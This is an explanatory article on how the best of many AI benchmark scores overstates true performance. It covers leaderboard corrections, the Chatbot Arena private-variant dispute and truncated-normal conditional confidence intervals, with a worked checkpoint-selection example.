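# Confidence intervals for the best of many AI evaluation scores: does the truncated-normal correction work?

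## Why does the best of many scores overstate performance?

The highest of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value of what it measures, an effect called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder often overestimated the prize's value the most. The same thing happens when an AI developer tests several versions of a system and reports the best result. To correct for this, statisticians treat the best score as a draw from a normal distribution cut off at the score it had to exceed (a *truncated* normal) and use that distribution to build a confidence interval. Whether this correction suits AI evaluations depends a good deal on how the overstatement arises.

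### Scores and their errors

An evaluation gives an AI system a set of questions, or items, and marks its answers. In the simplest case, each answer is right or wrong, and the score is the percentage right. A buyer or regulator wants to know how the system would do on new questions of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 overview from the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is the system's *true score*, which nobody observes directly.

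*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the usual method for measuring the uncertainty in a language model's score. It treats the questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite pool. A different draw would have given a slightly higher or lower score, and the *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation. When answers are marked right or wrong, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the observed score and $n$ is the number of questions. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95% *confidence interval*. If someone repeated the evaluation many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true score. An interval's *coverage* is the share that actually do.

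All of this assumes that somebody chose the system before seeing the scores, but developers often choose it afterwards. A *candidate* is any of the options they compare before keeping the best, and three kinds matter here.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, then score several and keep the best. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies this choice for models trained further on worked examples, mostly in mathematics. It finds that measuring a checkpoint's gain on the same questions used to pick it can overstate the gain, and it recommends treating the observed "best checkpoint" as an estimate that depends on the data.

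Prompts are the instructions given with each question, and their wording affects the score. Trying several is often legitimate. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, says that an evaluator who wants the upper bound of a model's ability may need to adjust prompts over successive runs. It says evaluators should document each change, and warns that this process can overfit, meaning that the chosen prompts can suit the quirks of that particular test.

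Tasks can also be candidates. For example, a developer might run one model on twenty tasks and announce only the five best results.

Most of the arithmetic uses one example, in which a lab saves eight checkpoints of a model and gives each the same 500 questions. The best checkpoint, the *winner*, gets 412 right, or 82.4%. The *runner-up* gets 409, or 81.8%. The winner's *lead* is 0.6 percentage points, or three questions. The standard error of the winner's score is $\sqrt{0.824 \times 0.176 / 500}$, about 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 79.1% to 85.7%. This *naive interval* is flawed because it would be exactly the same if the lab had saved only one checkpoint.

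### Why the maximum runs high

Each checkpoint's observed score is its true score plus an error. If the lab picked the checkpoint in advance, the errors average out to zero over repeated evaluations. But a checkpoint reaches the top of a list partly because it is good and partly because the questions happened to suit it, so the winner's error tends to be positive. The *overstatement* is the winner's observed score minus its true score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) define the winner's curse on AI leaderboards as the average overstatement and point out that sampling noise alone produces it. A private benchmark that no developer could have trained on therefore doesn't prevent it.

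The average overstatement cannot be negative if each candidate's score is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this without assuming normal distributions or unrelated errors. The truly best checkpoint, whether or not it won, has an observed score no higher than the winner's and a true score no lower. The winner's overstatement is therefore always at least as large as the truly best checkpoint's own error. That error averages zero, because the identity of the truly best checkpoint does not depend on the observed scores, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more.

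How large is it, then? The simplest case has $K$ equally good candidates whose errors are independent and normal, with the same standard error. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest error, and

$$\text{expected overstatement} = \text{standard error} \times \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)\right],$$

where the $Z$'s are independent standard normal draws (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The largest of $K$ draws falls below a value $z$ only if all of them do, which happens with probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single draw falls below $z$. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected maximum. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put it at 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. For eight it is about 1.42.

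In the example, the average overstatement is 1.42 × 1.7, or about 2.4 points. This is four times the winner's lead and equals about twelve of the 412 right answers. The overstatement in any one evaluation could be larger or smaller, but it would rarely be negative. The winner could score below its true score only if all eight errors were negative, which has a 1 in 256 chance.

The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from eight to sixteen adds only about a third of a standard error. The shortcut $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, sometimes used to estimate it, is a poor approximation for short lists. As Hu and Tang note, it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the correct figure is 1.03. For eight candidates, it would raise the estimated overstatement from 2.4 points to 3.5. The expected overstatement shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so using 2,000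 questions instead of 500 halves it to 1.2 points.

The figure of 2.4 points is closer to an upper limit than to an expected value, because it assumes independent errors and equally good candidates. Eight checkpoints that answer the same questions share much of their error, which reduces the overstatement by an amount that depends on how often they disagree. Real differences in quality also reduce it, because the winner is then often not the candidate with the largest error.

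### When one candidate is far ahead

If one candidate is truly better by a large enough margin, it gets the top score whatever the errors are. Picking the top score is then the same as choosing that candidate in advance, so its errors average zero again. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) describes the same effect question by question. The expected bias builds up while the candidates are close, and a question adds nothing to it once the leader is so far ahead that the question cannot change the order.

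Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", give numbers for three candidates with evenly spaced true values. With no gap at all the expected overstatement is 0.85 standard errors. It falls to 0.54 when neighbours are one standard error apart, to 0.21 at two and to 0.07 at three. Over the same range the chance of picking the truly best candidate rises from 0.33 to 0.98. For a test like the one in the example, three standard errors means about 5 points between each checkpoint and the next, which is a lot to ask of checkpoints from one training run. (The correction is worth knowing about. The original 2006 article had a simulation error and printed 0.22 where the right figure is 0.54, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old table.)

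The gaps in these results are between true scores, but a lab sees only the observed lead, which is partly luck. An observed lead of 0.6 points, about a third of one standard error, gives no reason to think that the winning checkpoint's true score is far above any other checkpoint's.

### What happens to the naive interval

With two independent candidates that have equal true scores, the naive 95% interval still covers the winner's true score 95% of the time, despite the bias. The interval falls entirely above the true score more often than it would for a single candidate and entirely below it less often, and the two changes cancel. With three or more candidates, they no longer cancel, and coverage drops below 95%. With eight such candidates, the naive interval contains the winner's true score only if no candidate's measured score is more than 1.96 standard errors above its true score. Each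 candidate meets this condition with probability 0.975, so all eight meet it with probability $0.975^8$, or about 82%. In nearly all of the misses, the whole interval is above the true score.

| Equal, independent candidates | Expected maximum (standard errors) | Expected overstatement at a standard error of 1.7 points | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 95% |
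| 4 | 1.03 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.4 | 82% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.3 | 8% |

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) found the same pattern for the best-performing treatment in a randomized trial. Coverage is reasonable with two treatments but can fall substantially with ten or fifty.

In *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of the statistical literature, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) ran a harsher simulation. For each of 2,000 datasets at each of three settings, they drew scores for 100 candidates with a standard error of 1 and put a naive 90% interval around the highest. When all 100 candidates were equally good, coverage was 0.0085, or 17 datasets out of 2,000. Coverage was this low because a 90% interval reaches only 1.645 standard errors below the score, while the largest of 100 errors is typically around 2.5 standard errors.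 When one candidate was 3.5 standard errors better than the rest, coverage rose to 0.779. At 7 standard errors it was 0.888, close to the nominal 0.90, because the best candidate almost always had the highest score.

A hundred candidates would be unusual for checkpoints but not for prompts. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions in each of twenty generations, so one run produced eighty prompts.

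### Two ways to count coverage

Coverage is a rate over repetitions, and the winner can change from one repetition to the next. Suppose the lab in the example reran its evaluation many times, with 500 fresh questions each time. The fifth checkpoint would win some reruns and the second would win others. *Unconditional coverage* is the share of all reruns in which the interval contains the true score of whichever checkpoint won. *Conditional coverage* is the same share among only the reruns won by one particular checkpoint. An interval has 95% conditional coverage if this share is at least 95% for every checkpoint that could win.

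Overall coverage can differ widely from coverage given which candidate won. In another simulation by Neufeld and Witten's team, one candidate was truly 4 standard errors better than the others, which were all equally good. The naive 90% interval covered the winner's true score in 85.2% of datasets overall, but coverage was 93.6% when the truly best candidate won and zero when any other candidate won. Another candidate could win only if its score was overestimated by so much that its true score fell below the interval. Overall coverage was still fairly close to 90% because this happened in only about one dataset in eleven.

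An interval that has conditional coverage for every possible winner also has unconditional coverage, because the overall coverage rate is a weighted average of the conditional rates. The reverse is not true, and statisticians disagree about which kind of coverage to require.

Under either definition, the target is the true score of the candidate that won, which need not be the best candidate. Andrews and colleagues explicitly ask how well the treatment that came top in the sample really works, rather than the treatment that is best in the population. They also take the selection rule as given and do not try to improve it. If the lab releases its fifth checkpoint, users get that checkpoint's performance, even if the second was truly better. An interval that contains the fifth checkpoint's true score is correct, but the lab needs a different analysis to learn whether it released the right checkpoint.

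## How large is the overstatement in AI evaluations?

On public AI leaderboards, the winner's score is typically about one percentage point too high, and almost four points too high in the worst case estimated so far. These figures cover only selection among published entries. Developers also choose among checkpoints and prompts before they publish, and outsiders rarely see the rejected candidates.

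Only part of the gain from choosing the best score is luck. If a lab tries eight prompts and one of them helps the model, picking that prompt raises the true score, and the improvement will carry over to new questions. A correction for selection should preserve that improvement. A model trained on the test questions scores higher on them than on new ones, even if the lab never compared it with anything else, and the correction cannot remove this contamination.

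### Public leaderboards

Xu and colleagues estimated the part due to luck on 14 benchmarks, with a method they call RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report). Ideally, one would rerun a leaderboard thousands of times with fresh tasks and see how far the winner's score exceeds its true score. RULER imitates this by redrawing from the tasks that already exist, a technique called the bootstrap. One of the benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI systems to fix 500 real software issues. On a snapshot with 173 systems, the method works like this:

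1. Put the results in a grid, with one row per task and one column per system.
2. Draw $m$ of the $N$ rows at random, with replacement, so the same task can come up twice. The default is $m = N^{0.9}$, or 268 of the 500 rows.
3. Score and rank all 173 systems on the drawn rows, and note which one wins.
4. Take that winner's score on the drawn rows and subtract its score on the full 500. The full score stands in for the truth, so the difference is the winner's overstatement in this small replica.
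5. Repeat 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$ (here 0.73), because a test with 268 tasks is noisier than one with 500.

Subtracting the result from the top score gives the adjusted score.

Two equally good systems will usually get slightly different scores on the full test. An ordinary bootstrap, which redraws all 500 rows, treats this chance gap as real, so the observed leader wins too many replicas and the estimated overstatement is too low. Drawing 268 rows instead makes each replica noisier, so equal systems swap places more often, as they should. But drawing too few rows obscures real gaps and makes the correction too large. In a simulation of two systems with true scores of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was too high by less than 0.01 points on average, but the default setting subtracted 0.18 points, and drawing only 41 rows subtracted 0.82.

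The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool. Because it keeps all the systems' results on a task together when it resamples, those results can be related in any way. The proof that it removes most of the bias on large tests makes the stronger assumption that the systems fall into tiers, with exactly equal true scores within each tier and clear gaps between tiers. Xu and his co-authors describe this as an idealization. When the real gaps are about as large as the noise, the correction can remove too little bias or too much.

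| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score (%) | Adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.53 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 0.12 |
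| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 |

Across the 14 benchmarks, the median adjustment is about 1 point. The two largest adjustments come from tests with only 50 tasks. Pooled LiveBench has 81 systems, but its leader is well ahead and loses only 0.12 points.

On SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and the adjustment lowers both by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. Because of the tie, this is the average of the adjustments for first and second place. The adjustment for first place alone would be 1.12 points. The standard error of a score of 79.2% on 500 tasks is about 1.8 points, so the adjustment is about half a standard error. With eight equally good, independent candidates, the overstatement would have been 1.42 standard errors. It was much smaller for the 173 real systems, probably because most of them are far below the top and all of them face the same tasks.

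An overstatement of half a standard error is still large enough to matter when the top scores are close. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.90 points. Those seven records may still reflect real improvements, because each replaced a record that was also the best of many scores, so some of the overstatement cancels in the difference between the two.

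More tasks would reduce the overstatement, but slowly. By the study's approximation, SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the expected overstatement down to half a point.

### How accurate the adjustments are

Xu and colleagues checked the correction in two ways. First, they randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, 200 times. Each time, they ranked the systems on one half, adjusted the winner's score, and compared it with the same system's score on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average absolute error from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than the adjustments in the table partly because half a test has about 1.4 times the bias of a full one.

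On some tests, the correction missed by much more than the average. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the winner's score on the first half was 7.83 points too high, and the correction removed only 4.61 of them. On the airline test, it removed 5.94 points when the error was only 4.35. Each half of these tests has just 25 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 250 tasks in each half, the correction reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18.

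The second check used 100 simulated leaderboards, where the true scores are known. The simulation gave each system an ability and each task a difficulty, both fitted to the SWE-bench Verified results. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average before correction and by 0.21 points after it. An ordinary bootstrap reduced the average overstatement to 0.46 points, and shrinking all the scores toward a common average reduced it to 1.10 points.

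The published adjustments depend on how many rows the method draws and on its treatment of tasks as independent. Of the settings tried, the default number of rows gives the smallest adjustment on every benchmark. Drawing 12 rows, the fewest tried, would raise the first-place adjustment on SWE-bench Verified from 1.12 points to 1.91, so the published adjustments may be somewhat low when the top scores are close. The method treats tasks as independent although SWE-bench Verified's 500 issues come from only 12 code repositories. Moving each repository's tasks together raised the first-place adjustment only slightly, from 1.12 points to 1.16. A similar change on Tau2-Bench's telecom test raised it from 0.18 to 1.05, but that test has only three groups of tasks, too few for a reliable estimate.

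RULER corrects the winner's score but gives no confidence interval for the true score. It does give a range of plausible ranks for each system, which runs from first to sixth for both SWE-bench Verified leaders. A buyer learns that 79.2% should be about 78.3%, but not how far the true score might be from 78.3%. In the simulation, the corrected score had a root mean squared error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 before correction. Most of the remaining error is ordinary sampling error, which no adjustment to the average can remove.

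The method also takes the list of entries as given. If a developer tests twenty versions in private and submits the best, RULER's grid has only one column for that developer. The study acknowledges that it does not cover the further bias from selective reporting or from adaptive submission, in which a developer uses earlier results to prepare the next entry.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

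In 2025, a dispute broke out over private choices of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers to their own question. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. An AI model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 14 points above should win about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased models on the site and published only the best result. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 matchups and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted ten private variants from Google, seven from Amazon, and 27 from Meta before it released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the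 same leaderboard. Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for.

The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they simulated the effect of picking the best. Their figures are inconsistent. A summary box in the May 2025 version gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ, and that they had chosen this amount arbitrarily.

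A more basic disagreement is over what counts as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation from the operators' side, says that the simulation mixes real differences in quality between variants with luck from a limited number of votes. The note counts only the luck as error, because a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find the better variants.

The two effects can be separated with numbers from the appendix by Singh and colleagues. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, and limited voting adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$. If both are normal, the best of $K$ variants has

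$$\text{expected overstatement} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}} \times \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)\right].$$

After 3,000 votes, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is about 6.3 points. The appendix's example has 50 variants and a $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ of 20 points. The expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25, so the best observed rating would be about 47 points above the average variant. (The appendix gives 56 because it uses the $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ shortcut.) Of those 47 points, about 43 are real and 4 are luck. If all 50 variants were identical, the gain would be 14 points, all of it luck.

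Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the figure for identical variants. The operators therefore have the better case on the size of the overstatement. The critics' point about fairness still holds, because a developer who can pick from 50 variants has an advantage over one who submits a single model, even if the gain is real.

Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and these new votes played no part in choosing which model to release. If the old votes stay in the rating, an equal number of new ones cuts the overstatement roughly in half. Arena said it would mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A fixed test of 500 questions gets no new data, so its overstatement remains until someone runs a new test.

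Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the two confidence intervals overlap, as they should for identical models, but a developer could still publish the higher rating. The best estimate for both copies is their average, about 1060, so reporting 1069 would overstate the rating by roughly 9 points. A second pair, two different versions of a larger model, got ratings of 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions, but one pair of ratings is not enough to tell how much.

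In another experiment in the same study, the researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, hardly changed, going from 66.5% to 65.9%. The ArenaHard gain is too large to be luck, and it is not contamination in the strict sense unless the training data included the test questions. The model probably got better at the kind of question that Arena users ask. If so, new questions of that kind would confirm the gain, even though it did not carry over to MMLU. Arena objected that ArenaHard relies on an AI judge and is therefore weak evidence about ratings based on human votes.

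### Spread across checkpoints, seeds and prompts

Studies of checkpoints, training runs and prompts have mostly measured how much scores vary, not how much the best score overstates true performance. As with the Arena variants, part of the variation reflects real differences in performance.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) compares four measures of how much benchmark scores vary in training. Two are the variation across models that differ only in their random starting values (the seed) and across models that differ only in the order of the training data. The other two are the variation from one checkpoint to the next, over a whole run and over its last few checkpoints. Variation among the last few checkpoints correlates with variation across seeds ($R^2$ = 0.82), across data orders (0.86) and across the whole run (0.95), so a lab can get a rough idea of how much a benchmark's scores depend on the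 seed without training more models. The lab still does not know how much of the variation would disappear on new questions, because two seeds produce different models and one may really be better.

The best-known figures for prompts are very large. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. For Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, the best prompt scored 45 points higher than the worst. Sampling error on a test with hundreds of questions is a few points at most, so these gaps must be mostly real. They also compare the best prompt with the worst, whereas the winner's overstatement depends on how many prompts score close to the top.

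A real difference in scores between prompts may not reflect a difference in the model's ability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the variation to rigid scoring, which often rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. The winning prompt may score highest because it produces answers in a form the scoring program accepts. That advantage would recur on new questions scored the same way, so a correction for selection would not remove it.

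Scores usually vary much less between similar prompts. *Promptception* (2025) covers models that take images as well as text, and groups its prompts into categories. In one category, a simple rewording moved the accuracy of commercial models by up to 15%, but the median standard deviation within a category was only 0.78 points. If a lab picked the best of eight prompts that varied this much, the winner would score about 1.1 points above the average prompt (1.42 × 0.78). Even if that whole gap were luck, the overstatement would be less than half of the 2.4 points calculated for eight equal and independent checkpoints, though still almost twice the winning checkpoint's 0.6-point lead.

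## How does the truncated-normal interval correct for selection?

The truncated-normal correction compares the winner's score only with scores that would also have won. When a candidate wins, its lead tends to be larger the higher its true score is, so the size of the lead is evidence about the true score. The interval contains the true scores for which the observed lead would be neither unusually small nor unusually large.

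For the winning checkpoint in the running example, the truncated-normal 95% interval is about 64% to 85.3%, and the corrected estimate is 79.5%. The naive interval is 79.1% to 85.7%.

### The distribution of a winning score

The simplest version assumes that the candidates' errors are independent and normal, and that the winner's standard error $\sigma$ is known. The winner's true score is $\mu$, its observed score is $x$ and the runner-up's observed score is $r$. In the example, $x$ is 82.4, $r$ is 81.8 and $\sigma$ is 1.70 points. Suppose the fifth checkpoint won.

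The correction treats the winner's identity and the runner-up's score as fixed. The best of the other seven checkpoints scored 81.8%, so the fifth wins whenever it scores higher. Without selection, its score would follow a normal curve centred on $\mu$. When it wins, its score follows only the part of that curve above 81.8%, scaled up so that the area is 1. The runner-up's score is called the *truncation point*.

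The distribution function of this truncated normal is

$$F(x;\mu,r)=\frac{\Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}=1-\frac{\bar\Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\bar\Phi\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right)},$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)=1-\Phi(z)$ is the area under the standard normal curve above $z$. The last fraction is the chance of scoring above $x$ divided by the chance of scoring above $r$. So $F$ is the share of the candidate's wins, against a runner-up at $r$, that would be as narrow as the observed one or narrower.

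### From the distribution to an interval

The true score $\mu$ is unknown, so we can't compute $F$ there, but we do know how $F$ is distributed there. Any continuous quantity falls in the lowest 2.5% of its own distribution 2.5% of the time, in the lowest half 50% of the time, and so on, so $F$ at the true score is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. This makes $F$ a *pivot*, a function of the data and the unknown true score whose distribution is the same whatever the true score is.

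In 95% of wins, the pivot lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The *conditional interval* collects every value of $\mu$ that would put it there. These values form one unbroken range because $F$ falls steadily as $\mu$ rises. To check this, take the logarithm of the tail ratio in the formula and differentiate it with respect to $\mu$. The result is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left[h\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-h\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],\qquad h(z)=\frac{\varphi(z)}{\bar\Phi(z)},$$

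where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The function $h$ increases with $z$, and $x$ is larger than $r$, so the difference is positive. The tail ratio therefore rises with $\mu$, and $F$ falls. In other words, better candidates win by more, and a narrow win becomes a smaller share of their wins.

Solving $F=0.975$ for $\mu$ gives the lower end of the interval, and solving $F=0.025$ gives the upper end. Solving $F=0.5$ gives a *median-unbiased* estimate, one that is too high in half of the candidate's wins and too low in the other half. A computer finds all three by trial and error. These are some of the values for the running example:

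| Supposed true score (%) | Chance of scoring above 81.8% | Chance of scoring above 82.4% | $F$, the share of wins at or below 82.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.3 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.025 |
| 82.4 | 0.638 | 0.500 | 0.22 |
| 79.5 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.50 |
| 75.0 | 0.00003 | 0.000007 | 0.79 |
| 64.4 | $8\times10^{-25}$ | $2\times10^{-26}$ | 0.975 |

The interval runs from 64.4% to 85.3%. If the checkpoint's true score were 85.3%, it would nearly always beat 81.8%, and only 2.5% of its wins would be by 0.6 points or less. If its true score were 64.4%, it would almost never win, but 97.5% of its wins would be by 0.6 points or less. The upper end is close to that of the naive interval, but the lower end is almost 15 points below the naive interval's lower end because the lead is so small.

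(The bottom row is also a trap for software. A program that computes the tail area as 1 minus $\Phi$ rounds both chances to zero and then divides zero by zero. A function for the logarithm of the tail area avoids the problem.)

### Why fix the runner-up's score?

It might seem enough to condition on the fact that the fifth checkpoint won. But then the distribution of its score would depend on how good the other checkpoints are. For the fifth checkpoint to win with a score of $x$, each of the others has to score below $x$, so the density of its winning score is proportional to

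$$\varphi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\prod_{j}\Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right),$$

with one factor for each losing checkpoint $j$, its true score $\mu_j$ and its standard error $\sigma_j$. That leaves seven more unknown true scores. Fixing the seven observed scores removes them all. Because the errors are independent, the losers' scores carry no information about the winner's own error. The problem shrinks to one normal curve with one cutoff and one unknown. (Real checkpoints answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the cutoff needs a different formula.)

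Only the highest of the seven losing scores affects the interval, since a checkpoint that beats the runner-up beats all the others too. The formula therefore doesn't include the number of candidates. The interval would be the same whether the lab had tried two checkpoints or eighty, as long as the top two scores were 82.4% and 81.8%.

The average overstatement grows with the number of candidates, and the correction accounts for this through the runner-up's score. More candidates tend to produce a narrower lead, which produces a larger correction. With equal and independent candidates, the average lead is 1.13 standard errors for two candidates, 0.57 for eight and 0.48 for sixteen. In the running example, the correction is 2.9 points, from 82.4% to 79.5%. It is based on the lead in this one evaluation, not on an average over all the leads that could have occurred.

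A reader can therefore compute the interval from three published numbers: the winner's score, its standard error and the runner-up's score. But the runner-up has to be the best of everything the lab tried and rejected, and readers can rarely check that.

When the fifth checkpoint wins, the interval contains its true score 95% of the time for any given runner-up score, and therefore 95% of the time across all its wins. The same argument applies to each of the other seven checkpoints, so the interval has 95% coverage conditional on which checkpoint wins, and also 95% unconditional coverage.

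### Where the method comes from

Statisticians were conditioning on which candidate won decades before this interval was developed. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017) credit Cohen and Sackrowitz, who in 1989 derived unbiased estimates for the population with the largest sample mean. In 2005, Sampson and Sill applied the same idea to the best-performing drug in a clinical trial.

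The general tool comes from work on the lasso, a regression method that picks a few useful variables out of many. The usual confidence intervals for the chosen variables don't account for this selection. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2016) showed that the data leading to a given choice of variables, with given signs for their coefficients, satisfy a list of linear inequalities. These inequalities define a polyhedron, so the paper's main step became known as the *polyhedral lemma*. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) contains a parallel result, under the title "Polyhedral selection as truncation".

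The lemma takes a normal data vector $y$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a selection event of the form $Ay\le b$, and a quantity of interest $\eta^Ty$. It splits the data into two independent parts. One part is $\eta^Ty$ itself, and the other is the remainder

$$z=y-c\,\eta^Ty,\qquad c=\frac{\Sigma\eta}{\eta^T\Sigma\eta}.$$

Once $z$ is fixed, each inequality limits $\eta^Ty$ from below, limits it from above or does not involve it at all. The tightest lower limit is

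$$\mathcal V^-(z)=\max_{j:(Ac)_j<0}\frac{b_j-(Az)_j}{(Ac)_j}.$$

The tightest upper limit is the corresponding minimum over the inequalities with $(Ac)_j>0$. Given the selection and $z$, the quantity of interest is a normal variable truncated to lie between these limits.

Picking a winner is a special case. In each inequality, a losing score minus the winning score is at most zero, so every $b_j$ is 0. With independent scores, $(Ac)_j$ is −1 and $(Az)_j$ is the score of candidate $j$. The lower limit is then the highest losing score, $r$, and there is no upper limit.

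Lee and colleagues tried the method on diabetes data, where the lasso kept four variables. For the variables with strong effects, the corrected intervals were almost the same as the naive ones. One variable was statistically significant in the naive analysis but not after the correction.

Fithian and colleagues turned the approach into a general theory, guided by the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their opening example, the cutoff is fixed instead of set by the runner-up. Scientists measure many quantities with a standard error of 1 and follow up only those whose estimates are more than 1 away from zero. The usual test declares an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 away from zero. Among the followed-up quantities whose true value is zero, this test wrongly declares an effect about 16% of the time instead of 5%. A threshold of 2.41,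 calculated from the truncated distribution, brings the rate back to 5%.

Their theory also shows that conditioning discards the win itself as evidence that a candidate is good and uses only the size of its score, given that it won. This is why the interval in the running example can extend down to a true score of 64.4%, even though a checkpoint that weak would essentially never have won.

### In what sense is it optimal?

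Andrews and colleagues worked out the case of a winner in detail, in a paper first posted in 2018 and published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024. They also proved that, given which candidate won, the truncated-normal estimate has an expected loss no higher than that of any other estimator that is median-unbiased whichever candidate wins. This holds for any measure of loss that never shrinks as the estimate moves further from the truth. The lower and upper ends of the interval are optimal in the same way among estimators that exceed the true score with probability 2.5% and 97.5%, respectively.

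So a method that met the same requirement without fixing the runner-up's score could do no better.

The theorem assumes that any combination of true scores is possible. But a lab knows that checkpoints from the same training run are usually about equally good, and a method that used this knowledge could be more precise. The theorem also covers only estimators that are median-unbiased for every possible winner, and an estimator without this property can still be closer to the truth on average. In simulations by Andrews and colleagues, with one candidate's true value set apart from the rest, the corrected estimate had a larger typical error than the uncorrected winning score when that gap was small.

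Despite this result, Andrews and colleagues recommend unconditional coverage as the default, which allows shorter intervals, including their own hybrid. They would require conditional coverage when which model wins affects whether anyone sees the result. For example, a lab might publish its comparison only if its newest checkpoint wins. If readers don't know the publication rule, only an interval with conditional coverage is safe under every rule of this kind.

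Neufeld and colleagues think conditional coverage should be the normal goal, because an interval with only average coverage can fail most often when the wrong candidate won. The analyst then chooses the wrong candidate and also misstates how well it performs. This is a good argument for a lab about to deploy one particular checkpoint, but it has less force for someone auditing hundreds of leaderboards, who mainly needs the error rate to be right overall. Neufeld and colleagues accept that the conditional requirement is sometimes so strict that almost nothing can be learned from the data.

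### A clear winner and a near tie

The correction makes almost no difference when one candidate is almost certain to win. Andrews and colleagues prove that as a candidate's probability of winning approaches 1, the conditional interval converges to the naive interval and the corrected estimate converges to the observed score. If the runner-up in the running example had scored 77.4%, five points behind the winner, the conditional interval would have been 78.9% to 85.7%.

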